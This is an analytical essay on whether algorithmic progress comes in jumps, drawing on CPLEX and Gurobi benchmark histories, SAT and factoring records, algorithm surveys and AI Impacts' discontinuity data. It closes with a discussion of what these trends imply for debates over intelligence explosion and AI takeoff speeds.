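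*Cutting planes* are extra constraints that remove fractional plans but no whole-number ones. Adding the protein and carbohydrate constraints together gives 3x + 3y ≥ 8, so x + y is at least 8/3. A sum of whole numbers can't be 8/3, so it must be at least 3. The new constraint x + y ≥ 3 removes the corner (4/3, 4/3), and the simplex method then finds a whole-number plan without branching.

### Twelve versions of CPLEX

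Robert Bixby, who founded CPLEX and later Gurobi, ran the most important test in late 2007. He recompiled twelve releases of CPLEX, from version 1.2 (1991) to version 11.0 (2007), and ran them on a bank of identical machines with default settings and a time limit of 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours (Bixby 2012, *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*).

The problems came from a library of 2,791 real-world integer programs. Bixby removed several hundred that were easy or near-duplicates, and 22 whose linear programs were too hard. That left 1,852 according to *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015), though the 2012 article gives 1,892. For each pair of consecutive versions, he took the problems that at least one of them had solved, divided the older version's time by the newer version's, and calculated the geometric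 mean of these ratios.

| New version | Speedup over the previous version |
|---|---|
| 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 3.0 (1994) | nearly 5.5 |
| 6.0 | little or none |
| 6.5 (1998) | over 10 |
| The other seven, multiplied together | about 170 |
| All eleven steps, multiplied together | 29,530 |

The seven steps in the combined row average about a 2.1-fold speedup each. On a logarithmic scale, version 6.5 accounts for 22 percent of the total speedup, and versions 2.1, 3.0 and 6.5 together account for half. At the average pace of the other ten steps, a tenfold speedup would have taken between four and five years. Version 6.5 therefore meets a three-year threshold for a jump but not a ten-year one.

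Bixby attributes the jump in speed at version 3.0 to a mature dual simplex method. After a solver branches or adds a cut, the old solution breaks one constraint, and its objective value is slightly better than any feasible solution can achieve. The dual method can start from such a solution, so a better dual method speeds up every node of the search tree.

### Thirty years of unused theory

Almost nothing in version 6.5 was new. Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson had used cutting planes in 1954 to find the shortest tour of 42 cities, and Ralph Gomory developed general cutting-plane algorithms later that decade. In 1983 and 1987, two groups of researchers added cuts and better preprocessing to existing commercial solvers and solved real problems that had seemed intractable. Even so, commercial integer programming solvers in the late 1990s still used largely the same basic methods as in the 1970s.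 They had become faster only because computers and linear programming had.

For version 6.5, the CPLEX team tried to include as much of this backlog as possible. Bixby writes that the new generation of solvers included several families of cuts, many small ways to simplify a problem, quick searches for good plans, and better rules for branching. For example, CPLEX 5.0, from 1997, needed 3,466 seconds and 489,870 nodes to solve one supply-chain problem. Version 11.0 added 215 cuts and solved it in 0.63 seconds, after 12 nodes.

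Bixby attributes the slow adoption of cuts to the success of the 1970s solvers, which worked well enough to dominate the field and then held it back. Those solvers were also closed systems, so researchers found it awkward to add cuts and solve the linear program again until CPLEX offered its linear solver as a component that other programs could call. Cuts probably also became more attractive once the dual simplex method could quickly re-solve a problem after each addition.

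This is the clearest measured jump in any of the series so far, and it came from adopting known ideas. If the company had added one family of cuts every few years from the mid-1980s, its customers might have seen the same total improvement without a jump. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes progress in such solvers as cumulative, with no single technique explaining it. Bixby's result is compatible with that description because version 6.5 contained many techniques in one release.

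The size of the jump depends on the problems tested. Koch and colleagues describe an earlier test in which Bixby's team ran versions 5.0 (1997) and 8.0 (2002) on 758 problems. Version 8.0 was on average about 12 times as fast, even though the period includes version 6.5 and several other releases. On problems that had taken version 5.0 more than 27 hours, it was on average 528 times as fast.

### The total nobody observed

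The figure of 29,530 is less certain than the speedups for the individual steps, because Bixby obtained it by multiplying them. He calls the result "projected". Koch and colleagues report that when Andrea Lodi compared versions 1.2 and 11.0 directly, the average speedup over 1,734 problems was only 67.9.

An invented case with three versions, A, B and C, shows how the two calculations can diverge:

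| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem P | 100 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Problem Q | timeout | timeout | 300 s |

The comparison of A with B leaves out Q, which neither version solved, and gives a speedup of 100. The comparison of B with C counts B's timeout as 30,000 seconds, so the speedups are 1 for P and 100 for Q, and their geometric mean is 10. Multiplying the results of the two comparisons gives 1,000, but comparing A directly with C gives 100 for each problem. The figure of 1,000 is right only if B was much faster than A on Q, which nobody could observe.

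The direct comparison understates progress. Version 1.2 solved 15.0 percent of the problems within the limit and version 11.0 solved 67.1 percent, so the old version's time is unknown for more than half of them, as with the timeouts in the SAT data. Even so, the apparent rate of progress depends heavily on which of the two figures is used. A factor of 29,530 in sixteen years means speed grew 1.9-fold a year, which is the basis for Grace's statement that integer programming solvers doubled in speed every year. If the factor is 67.9, speed grew 30 percent a year.

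The estimate of the jump at version 6.5 doesn't have this weakness, because Bixby compared neighbouring versions directly. If anything, the time limit made the jump look smaller than it was.

### Gurobi from 2009 to 2015

Gurobi's first release, in 2009, performed about as well as CPLEX 11.0. Bixby gives the speedups of the next six releases as 2.4, 2.2, 1.3, 2.0, 2.2 and 1.4, for a combined speedup of 38.6. None is close to the jump of 1998. The first two of these six releases arrived within eleven months and made the solver 5.1 times faster, but the remaining gain, a factor of about 7.6, took more than five years.

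These are the company's own measurements, and they vary with the test. Bixby put the gain from version 1.0 to version 5.0 at a factor of 16.2 in 2012 and 12.8 in 2015. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* points out that he also designed the CPLEX benchmark and, as head of Gurobi, had an incentive to show a lot of progress.

Multiplying the CPLEX and Gurobi figures gives a speedup of over 1.1 million times since 1991. Bixby uses this figure to compare running 2015 software on a 1991 machine with running 1991 software on a 2015 machine, and estimates that the first would be about 400 times faster. He calculated this ratio without running the experiment, assuming that software and hardware gains multiply without interacting. A 1991 machine would also have had too little memory for many of the problems that modern solvers handle.

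### Grötschel's production plan

The field's most famous speedup is for a single linear program, a production-planning problem. PCAST's *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report to the US president by a council of science advisers, credits the example to Martin Grötschel, a mathematician in Berlin. The problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, a 43-millionfold improvement. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. The council used this as its main numerical evidence that algorithms had improved performance more than hardware had in many areas.

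The figures apparently go back to another of Bixby's tests. His slides describe a production-planning problem with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, which he ran on a 2 GHz Pentium 4:

| Version of CPLEX | Time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1988) | 29.8 days | 1 |
| 5.0 (1997) | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| 9.0 (2003) | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

The algorithmic factor was measured on fixed hardware. All three versions used Dantzig's simplex method, so the gain came from better implementations of an old method. The 82 years were probably calculated rather than measured, since they equal the Pentium's 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000, the estimated hardware gain. A typical computer of 1988 could hardly have held the problem in memory. According to Koch and colleagues, the largest linear program that fit on one test machine with 512 megabytes of memory in 1999 had about as many variables as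 this one.

Grace thought the production plan was very likely chosen as an example because its speedup was so large, and Bixby's averages support this. Across a collection of linear programs, algorithms became about 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004, and machines about 1,600 times faster. The algorithmic gain was a thirteenth of the gain on the production plan. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contributed 52 percent of the average improvement, compared with 61 percent for the production plan.

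A single problem is also a poor measure because solvers differ so much on individual cases. Koch and colleagues describe three commercial solvers with about the same average speed on a standard collection, yet one could be 1,000 times faster than another on a particular problem. Reordering the constraints can also change a running time substantially. Grace calculated that the speed of solving the production plan roughly doubled every year in both periods, but with only three dates, we can't tell whether progress within each period was smooth or came in a jump.

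*Designing a Digital Future* gives the production plan as only one example, and also reports that algorithms for integer programs improved by a factor of about 30,000 between 1991 and 2008. That number closely matches the product of the speedups between CPLEX versions, so both of the report's figures seem to depend on tests of one company's software. Gurobi's later *Mathematical Optimization Past Present and Future (Part 2)* credits linear programming algorithms with a speedup of five million between 1988 and 2004, but in Bixby's measurements that figure is the combined gain from algorithms and machines.

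The average figures include a burst of rapid progress. In the mid-1980s, many specialists believed linear programming software had improved about as far as it could. Interior-point methods then became a serious competitor to the simplex method, and both improved quickly in the 1990s. AT&T's attempt to sell Karmarkar's method largely failed, but the interest it created helped revive work on the simplex method. By Bixby's account, the standard algorithms hardly improved for at least a decade after 2004.

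### From 2001 to 2020

Koch and colleagues' comparison of old and new solvers extends the record to more recent years. One of the four researchers worked for FICO, which sells a solver, but the team compared products from several companies. For each problem they took the fastest old solver and the fastest new one, so no company's bad release could distort the result.

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 42 percent of the progress on linear programs and 57 percent on integer programs. The 50-fold algorithmic gain on integer programs works out to 22 percent a year. That is far below the yearly doubling Bixby projected, and not much below the rate in Lodi's direct comparison for the earlier period. However, the 50-fold figure is based on only 105 of the study's 339 integer programs, because the old solvers could not finish the others within a day.

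The combined speedup from new software and a new machine varied widely between problems. One problem that had taken 54 seconds on a Pentium III took 1.62 seconds, a speedup of 33. Another fell from 116,745 seconds to 2.67, a speedup of 43,725, because the new solver needed one node instead of 28,354. The number of problems solved without branching rose from 2 to 25, out of 339.

Of the 149 problems that only the new solvers could finish, 123 took them under ten minutes, and the geometric mean time for all 149 was 104 seconds. The team rejected dividing a day by 104 seconds to get an 830-fold speedup, because the old solvers might have needed two days or a thousand years.

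The old solvers seem to have come close to solving few of the problems they left unsolved. They took between two and 24 hours on only 14 problems, so giving them twelve times as long added very little. A faster computer would have had much the same effect. Most of the problems they couldn't solve became solvable mainly because better algorithms made the search tree smaller.

The team also warned that each new idea now helps a smaller share of problems. If so, even a breakthrough on one type of problem would barely change the average, and progress from one release to the next should be steadier than in the 1990s.

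### Linear programs on graphics processors

As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors. These chips are best at applying the same operation to large blocks of numbers, while traditional solvers spend much of their time on systems of equations in which nearly every coefficient is zero.

*First-order methods* avoid solving such systems. In the canteen problem, such a method would give protein and carbohydrate each a price. If the current plan contains too little protein, the price of protein rises. If a packet's nutrients are worth more than the packet costs, the plan includes more of that food. After many small adjustments, both prices settle at a third of a euro per unit, and the plan settles at 4/3 packets of each food. At those prices, each packet's nutrients are worth what the packet costs. Each round of adjustments needs little more than multiplying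 the table of constraints by a list of numbers, which a graphics processor can do quickly even when the table is huge.

By July 2026, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cited more effective use of graphics processors as a source of continuing progress in linear programming. Any such speedup combines new hardware with code written for it, as with the factoring records of September 2026. Its size also depends on the accuracy required, because first-order methods often reach a rough answer quickly but need many more iterations for a precise one. They also don't normally end at an exact corner of the feasible region.

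Solution times can fall the most for the largest linear programs. One from 2008, with 29 million variables, took CPLEX 139 days in 2009, at 56 hours per step, because the calculation didn't fit in the computer's memory. By 2021, a much larger machine with modern software solved it in 16.5 hours without a graphics processor.

Most integer programs would benefit less. In 2015 Gurobi failed to find any whole-number solution for 107 of the 3,550 problems in its library, and Bixby attributed 54 of those failures, about 1.5 percent of the library, to slow linear programs. Branch and bound also solves long sequences of nearly identical linear programs. The dual simplex method can start each one from the previous answer, an advantage that a faster way to solve one huge linear program from scratch doesn't replace.

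## How often jumps occur, and why many advances leave no visible step

Individual problems often go from impossible to easy because of a single idea, while the average speed of solvers mostly rises steadily. Grace noticed this contrast in the SAT competitions, where improvements on particular problems varied widely but averaged out to a modest yearly gain. A small calculation shows how both can be true.

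Suppose a benchmark contains 100 problems. Each becomes 1,000 times faster exactly once, in a year drawn at random from a 20-year period, and doesn't improve otherwise. For any single problem, progress could hardly be lumpier. In an average year five of the 100 problems make their leap, and the geometric mean speed rises by a factor of 1,000^(5/100), or 1.41. Chance moves the number up and down, but in about three years out of four it lies between three and seven. The result depends on the size of the benchmark:

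| Problems in the benchmark | Typical yearly gain in mean speed |
|---|---|
| 1 | none in 19 years, 1,000-fold in one |
| 10 | none in 60% of years, twofold or more in the rest |
| 100 | 1.2-fold to 1.6-fold |
| 1,000 | 1.35-fold to 1.48-fold |

With 100 problems, fitting three years' worth of progress into one year would require 15 jumps. The chance of that is about 1 in 7,000.

Averaging hides jumps on individual problems only if they happen independently. If one idea makes 30 of the 100 problems a thousand times faster in the same year, the geometric mean rises eightfold, which is six years of progress in this example. The gains from Chaff and CPLEX 6.5 show up in averages because each sped up many kinds of problem at once.

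Slow adoption also smooths the curve of progress. If a method is 100 times faster and a tenth of users switch to it each year, the geometric mean of users' speeds rises 1.6-fold a year for ten years. When a single company controls adoption, it can instead create a jump, as happened when CPLEX 6.5 gave customers decades of accumulated ideas in one release.

Many methods are also no faster than their rivals when they first appear. The number field sieve was at first only as fast as the quadratic sieve, and GRASP was slower than simpler solvers on some formulas. If a new method starts out as fast as the old one and tuning makes it 30 percent faster every year, it will be about ten times faster after nine years, without a jump in any single year.

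Infrequent measurement can also hide a jump. If a program normally becomes 1.4 times faster each year and one year also gets a sudden threefold speedup, yearly measurements would show a 4.2-fold gain for that year. Measurements every two years would show an average gain of 2.4-fold per year, and measurements every ten years would show 1.56-fold per year, which would not look like a jump. SAT competitions and new solver releases come every year or two, which is often enough to reveal a step equal to five years of normal progress, but not to tell whether it came from one idea or from several in the same interval.

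### Steps that no new method caused

Measurement can also create steps. Suppose a benchmark stops each run after 3,600 seconds and records a timeout as 100 times the limit. A program that needs 3,610 seconds gets a recorded time of 360,000 seconds. After a 1 percent speedup, it finishes in 3,574 seconds, and its recorded time falls by a factor of about 100.

Records have a similar problem, because the effort behind them varies. At current lengths, a team that uses ten times as much computation as its predecessor can factor a number about 24 digits longer. The factoring record has risen by an average of 4.1 digits a year since 1970, so a tenfold increase in computation alone produces a step equal to almost six years of average progress. If the next team uses an ordinary amount of computation, the record then seems to stall.

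*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes several such cases outside computing. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile. The gun was inaccurate, its payload was small, and its main purpose was to frighten Parisians. Such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone had a reason to build it.

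The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had already flown at roughly the speed of a liner, but it couldn't fly far enough to compete. Aeroplanes gained speed and range over the next 16 years, but the gains in speed didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until aeroplanes could fly the whole way, and then they all appeared in it at once. Moving the factoring sieve to graphics processors in 2026 had a similar effect.

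### Breakthroughs that exist only on paper

Some of the largest theoretical advances change no measurement. In the 3SUM problem, a program must decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the list, then takes each number in turn and looks for two others that bring the sum to zero. It first tries the smallest and largest numbers in the list. If the sum of the three is too small, it replaces the smaller of the two with the next number up, and if the sum is too large, it replaces the larger with the next number down. This takes about n steps for each number, or about n² in total.

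For decades, researchers improved on the n² running time for 3SUM only by factors that grow like powers of log n. Many came to believe that no algorithm could achieve a smaller exponent, and they used that assumption to argue that dozens of other problems were also hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted the assumption in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* with an algorithm that takes n^1.9992 steps. Anthropic's model Claude found the method, and the two computer scientists simplified and extended it.

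Ignoring constants, the new exponent reduces the work by a factor of n^0.0008, or 1.02 for a list of a billion numbers. Halving the work would take a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. The older kind of improvement, a speedup by a single factor of log n, reduces the work by a factor of about 30 for a billion numbers. The new exponent saves more than that kind of speedup only when n has more than 5,000 digits.

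Another obstacle is the size of the hidden constants, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. They describe the algorithms as potentially impractical in their current form. The algorithm calculates selected entries in the product of an N × D matrix and a D × N matrix. It runs a known recursive method for multiplying matrices but skips every branch that doesn't contribute to a selected entry. In its simplest form, the proof requires D to be at least 4 and N to be at least D¹⁸, so the smallest N it covers is about 69 billion.

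The same algorithm speeds up many related problems. For example, finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network with n points now takes n^2.9995 steps instead of n³. Other researchers found improvements within days. By mid-November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) had presented a version that avoids matrix multiplication and takes about five pages to explain. Simplifications like this might one day lead to useful code, and if so, the gain would probably appear gradually.

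In October 2026, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT (formulas with at most three literals per clause) must grow exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a formula must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older ones. For counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin's improvements lowered this size from about 2^33,858 clauses to 2^420, or about 10¹²⁶, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is still 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

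Better constants won't close this gap, because Majdoddin proved that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can gain anything on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables. OpenAI's algorithm falls outside the class but is no more practical. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries all assignments on any formula that could fit in a computer's memory.

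A graph of solver performance would show no step in October 2026, and even the theory may need only modest repairs. Hundreds of proofs that some problem is hard assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual way of constructing such proofs still works with a weaker assumption, which remains plausible.

### A survey of 113 problems

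Sherry and Thompson's survey of algorithms is the best available check on whether the famous cases are typical. They used the coursework of 20 leading universities to identify 11 fields of computer science, then chose one widely used textbook per field for each decade since the 1960s, where one existed. They identified 113 *families* from these 57 textbooks, each containing all the algorithms for one problem, such as sorting by comparison. They then traced each family's history through more than 1,137 research papers.

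The survey counted an algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case running time grew more slowly with problem size than that of any earlier algorithm in its family. It covered only methods that find exact answers, and it left out quantum algorithms and gains from running on several processors. It found 163 improvements to the 113 original algorithms, an average of 1.44 per family.

A typical success came in the problem of finding the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum in a list. The first method, from 1977, took n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Within five years, researchers had reduced that to n², then to n log n, and finally to n, where progress stopped because any method has to read the whole list. For a million numbers, this reduced the steps by a factor of a trillion. Spread over the 42 years to 2019, that gain would look like steady improvement of 93 percent a year.

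Just under half of the families showed little or no progress, even on large problems. At the other extreme, 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, because researchers replaced an exponential method with a much faster one. The rest depend heavily on problem size:

| Problem size (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median family's improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
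| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family improves faster than hardware only for problems of about a trillion items. Claims that algorithms generally improve as fast as computers therefore hold at best for large data sets.

A typical algorithm family improves in large, infrequent steps, while processor speed grew steadily. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 percent of the families known at the time, and the share fell in later decades. If a problem's best algorithm took n³ steps, the chance of someone finding an n² algorithm was 1.55 percent per year. Sherry and Thompson count improvements only from 1940, so their sample covers at most 80 years for any family. The average family therefore improved at least once every 55 years. If the average family was 45 years old in 2019, the rate was one improvement every 31 years.

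The survey counts only changes in how running time grows with problem size, so its steps aren't the same as jumps in measured performance. Tuning can't count. The 43,500-fold speedup on Grötschel's production plan would count as zero, because all three versions of CPLEX used Dantzig's simplex method. Replacing one exponential method with another also counts as no effective improvement, which would exclude clause learning and Chaff. The new 3SUM algorithm would count, although it saves only 1 percent of the work for a million numbers. Counting this way was bound to make progress look lumpy, just as averaging over hundreds of problems tends to make it look smooth.

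Ignoring constants could also make the jumps look too large. Sherry and Thompson checked this by working out the actual number of computational steps for the first and last algorithms in 65 percent of the families, mostly from the outlines in the original papers. The improvements were nearly the same size with constants included, so enormous constants seem to be unusual. But the families they couldn't check may well be the ones with the most complicated algorithms. One known exception is matrix multiplication, where nobody seems to have implemented the record-setting methods of 1990 and later. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a preprint in November 2026, with a partly computer-checked proof, that puts the best possible exponent at exactly 9/4. The best known exponent had been about 2.37. For matrices with 10,000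 rows, the difference is a factor of three if constants are ignored, but it will affect measured speeds only if somebody can turn the proof into a fast program.

### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, measured jumps in technologies from bridges to explosives. It measured each jump by how many years earlier the advance arrived than the past trend predicted. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years, so the machine is 95 years early.

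The researchers looked at 38 trends in about 21 areas and recorded every advance that was at least ten years ahead of its trend. They called an advance *large* if it was at least 100 years ahead, and *robust* if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it.

| | All | Large | Robust | Both large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

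The 88 jumps came from 63 events, because a single event can appear in several trends. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and nuclear weapons, produced jumps that were both large and robust. The average trend had 0.001 such jumps per year, and they contributed 14 percent of all progress. More than three quarters of the 88 jumps weren't robust, meaning they came from trends too irregular to extrapolate with confidence.

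Jumps can also disappear when a different curve is used to project past growth. The size of the British navy's largest warships shows eleven jumps by one measure and six by another if the expected growth is linear or exponential, but none if it is faster than exponential. The giant steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend by the usual method, but only 11 to 13 years ahead with the faster curve.

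AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its figures are a loose upper limit for similar technologies. The differences between types of measure are probably more informative. A *feature* measure tracks a quality like height or size that is only part of what users want, while a *performance* measure comes close to tracking how well the product serves its purpose.

| Type of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps |
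|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 13 | 73 |
| Basic physical features | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 5 |

Someone with enough money can suddenly increase a feature, such as the height of the tallest tower, but it is harder to suddenly improve performance, meaning how well a product does its job. The length of the longest factored number resembles a feature, and the average speed of an integer programming solver resembles performance. The comparison between features and performance is weak because it includes so few performance trends, but it suggests that factoring records should show more jumps than solver speeds.

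### A count for SAT, factoring, integer programming and simulation

None of the works discussed so far counts jumps across these four kinds of problem. The count below is new and uses figures from the preceding sections. It follows AI Impacts' rule, which divides the progress in a step by the usual yearly rate and then subtracts the years since the previous data point. For speedups, the division uses logarithms.

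The usual rate is the average over roughly the ten years before the step, or over all earlier data if the record is shorter or has no point near the start of that period. Some series have no usable earlier trend, so Chaff and over-relaxation are compared with the progress that followed them, and the CPLEX versions and cluster updates with the rest of their series. The SAT figures are the number of formulas solved out of the 5,355 in the competition's anniversary set, and the simulation figures are for grids with 64 points on a side.

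| Step | Progress | Usual yearly rate | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause learning (1996) | no gain | – | none |
| Chaff (2001) | 920 formulas in 4 years | 105 formulas | 4.7 |
| Kissat (2020) | 183 formulas in 1 year | 61 formulas | 2.0 |
| Number field sieve (1996) | 1 digit in 2 years | 3.8 digits | none |
| RSA-155 (August 1999) | 15 digits in 6 months | 3.6 digits | 3.7 |
| RSA-200 (2005) | 24 digits in 1 week | 4.3 digits | 5.6 |
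| RSA-250 (2020) | 10 digits in 3 months | 0.8 digits | 12 |
| RSA-260 and RSA-896 (2026) | 20 digits in 6.5 years | 1.76 digits | 4.8 |
| CPLEX 3.0 (1994) | 5.5-fold | 1.7-fold | about 2 |
| CPLEX 6.5 (1998) | tenfold | 1.65-fold | about 4 |
| Over-relaxation (1954) | 106-fold in 9 years | 1.14-fold | 26 |
| Fourier method (1965) | 16-fold in 11 years | 1.26-fold | 1 |
| Multigrid | 1.4-fold over the Fourier method | 1.26-fold | none |
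| Cluster updates (1987) | 3,600-fold | 1.37-fold | about 26 |

The simulation entries are the least certain. The figures for Poisson's equation come from formulas, not timed programs. The usual rate for cluster updates comes from Landau's estimate of total progress in spin models, and nothing is subtracted for waiting time because the dates of the other gains are unknown.

None of the four factoring jumps came from a new sieve. RSA-155 took four times as much computation as RSA-140, which explains most of that jump. RSA-250 is the largest jump outside simulation, at 12 years. The record had hardly moved in the previous ten years, so even an ordinary increase in effort looks large by comparison.

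The five series cover 140 years in total: 28 for SAT (1994 to 2022), 33 for factoring (1993 to 2026), 24 for integer programming (1991 to 2015), 30 for Poisson's equation (1945 to 1975) and 25 for spin models (1970 to 1995). Eight steps were at least three years early. That is 0.057 jumps per series per year, or about one per series every 18 years.

With so few events, chance alone could have changed the result a lot. If jumps arrive independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and it is possible to calculate which rates fit the observed count. For eight events in 140 years, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.025 to 0.113 a year. The table shows how the rate changes with the threshold and with the choice of steps, with the interval in brackets:

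| | At least 3 years early | At least 5 | At least 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All series (140 years) | 8 jumps: 0.057 (0.025–0.113) | 4 jumps: 0.029 (0.008–0.073) | 3 jumps: 0.021 (0.004–0.063) |
| Without simulation (85 years) | 6 jumps: 0.071 (0.026–0.154) | 2 jumps: 0.024 (0.003–0.085) | 1 jump: 0.012 (0.000–0.066) |
| Without simulation, and only jumps that needed new methods or code (85 years) | 3 jumps: 0.035 (0.007–0.103) | none: 0 (0–0.043) | none: 0 (0–0.043) |

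Raising the threshold from three years to ten cuts the overall rate by more than half. Two of the three jumps that remain are in simulation, where people remember the old methods largely because the new ones were so much better. The third is the factoring of RSA-250, which needed no new method.

The last row contains Chaff, CPLEX 6.5 and the factoring burst of 2026. All three were about three and a half to five years early, so slightly different assumptions could move them across the five-year line. Chaff is the clearest example, because it would have been roughly 7 to 17 years early if measured on the hard chip-design formulas where it was 10 to 100 times faster than its rivals, and at the rate of 24 percent a year that Grace's competition data imply for later solvers.

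The choice of formulas matters just as much for the other SAT solvers. On the 2022 competition's formulas, Chaff wasn't early, because most of them were too hard for it. The winners of 2005, 2016 and 2020 were early by 4.1, 3.1 and 5.2 years on those formulas, so the total at the three-year threshold would rise from eight to ten. Clause learning was more than 40 years early when measured only on bf1355-638, one of the formulas Marques-Silva selected, but it brought no gain on the anniversary set.

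Subtracting the waiting time also lowers the count. If every step counted in full, however long the gap before it, CPLEX 3.0, the Fourier method and two more factoring records would pass the three-year threshold, bringing the total to 12. The Poisson intervals account only for chance, not for any of these choices, and they assume that jumps are independent, which is doubtful when one advance can prompt the next.

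Outside simulation, steps that needed new methods or code occurred about once every 28 years per series at the three-year threshold, with an interval of once in 10 years to once in 137 years.

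## What the series have been taken to imply about sudden progress in AI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines than they could. Those machines could then design still better ones, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". MIRI collected Grace's data to help study how such an explosion might unfold. Grace reasoned that if algorithms reliably become twice as good every six months to five years, an explosion might take about that long.

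Larger jumps would make the change more abrupt and could put one project far ahead, depending on how fast others can copy the advance. A step worth four years of ordinary progress gives its inventors a four-year lead if they can keep the method secret, but only a few months' lead if rivals can reproduce it in that time.

### Improvement that feeds on itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the main case for an abrupt change. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) illustrates it with a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average. In the first reactor, in 1942, the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had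 reached the same average on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

The delay before reinvestment matters as much as the return. An AI that improves by rewriting its own code might reinvest its gains within hours, while one that needs new chip factories has to wait years. Yudkowsky compared an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 0.1 percent in an hour. Compounded hourly for a year, the second returns about 6,300-fold.

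Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution as evidence that the returns are high. Natural selection is slow and inefficient, yet it doesn't seem to have needed ten times as long for each successive improvement in our ancestors' brains. A designer that got smarter as it went along should make such improvements faster and faster. He conceded that the fossil record is hard to quantify.

A simple model shows what this argument requires. Suppose the efficiency of AI software grows as E^r, where E is all the research done so far and r measures the returns to research. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research per year is proportional to efficiency. The time needed to double E is then proportional to E^(1−r), so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before:

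| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling, compared with the previous one |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer |
| 1 | the same |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter |
| 2 | half as long |

When r is above 1, progress accelerates until something outside the model, such as a physical limit, stops it. The model doesn't include jumps. Smooth progress can accelerate this way, and lumpy progress can still slow down if r is low. The smooth curves in Grace's survey are therefore weak evidence against Yudkowsky.

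The model gives less support to another of Yudkowsky's claims. In a 2008 passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement should either peter out or take off, and that a gradual course between the two would need an unlikely coincidence. Exactly exponential growth does require r to equal 1, but growth would look gradual for a long time across a fairly wide range of values. At 1.1, ten doublings of research only halve the time the next one takes, and at 0.5, efficiency keeps rising linearly.

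### Many small gains

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on these questions in 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to develop like the Industrial Revolution, with many people inventing and improving many technologies over decades or longer, and each technology making others possible.

On this view, an AI that tries to improve itself is competing with the rest of the world economy, which also improves AI and can use AI to do so. One project contributes only a tiny part of all progress in computer science, and it gains more by buying and copying other people's advances than by working alone. It could pull far ahead only if it found an unusually large advance and kept it to itself. Gradual progress could still be fast. Hanson has predicted that an economy run by machine intelligence would take between a month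 and a year to double in size.

The disagreement over one project's lead therefore depends on lumpiness. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson thinks AI is unlikely to be lumpy enough to arrive without much warning. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he proposed testing this with citations, because larger advances attract more of them and their distribution looks much the same across research fields. He would change his mind if citations in recent machine learning were much more concentrated than usual.

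The test has weaknesses. In almost every field, a few papers receive a large share of the citations, so a field with ordinary lumpiness can still produce some very large advances. Citations also measure the influence of ideas rather than gains in performance. For example, CPLEX 6.5 made integer programming ten times faster in one release with almost no new ideas.

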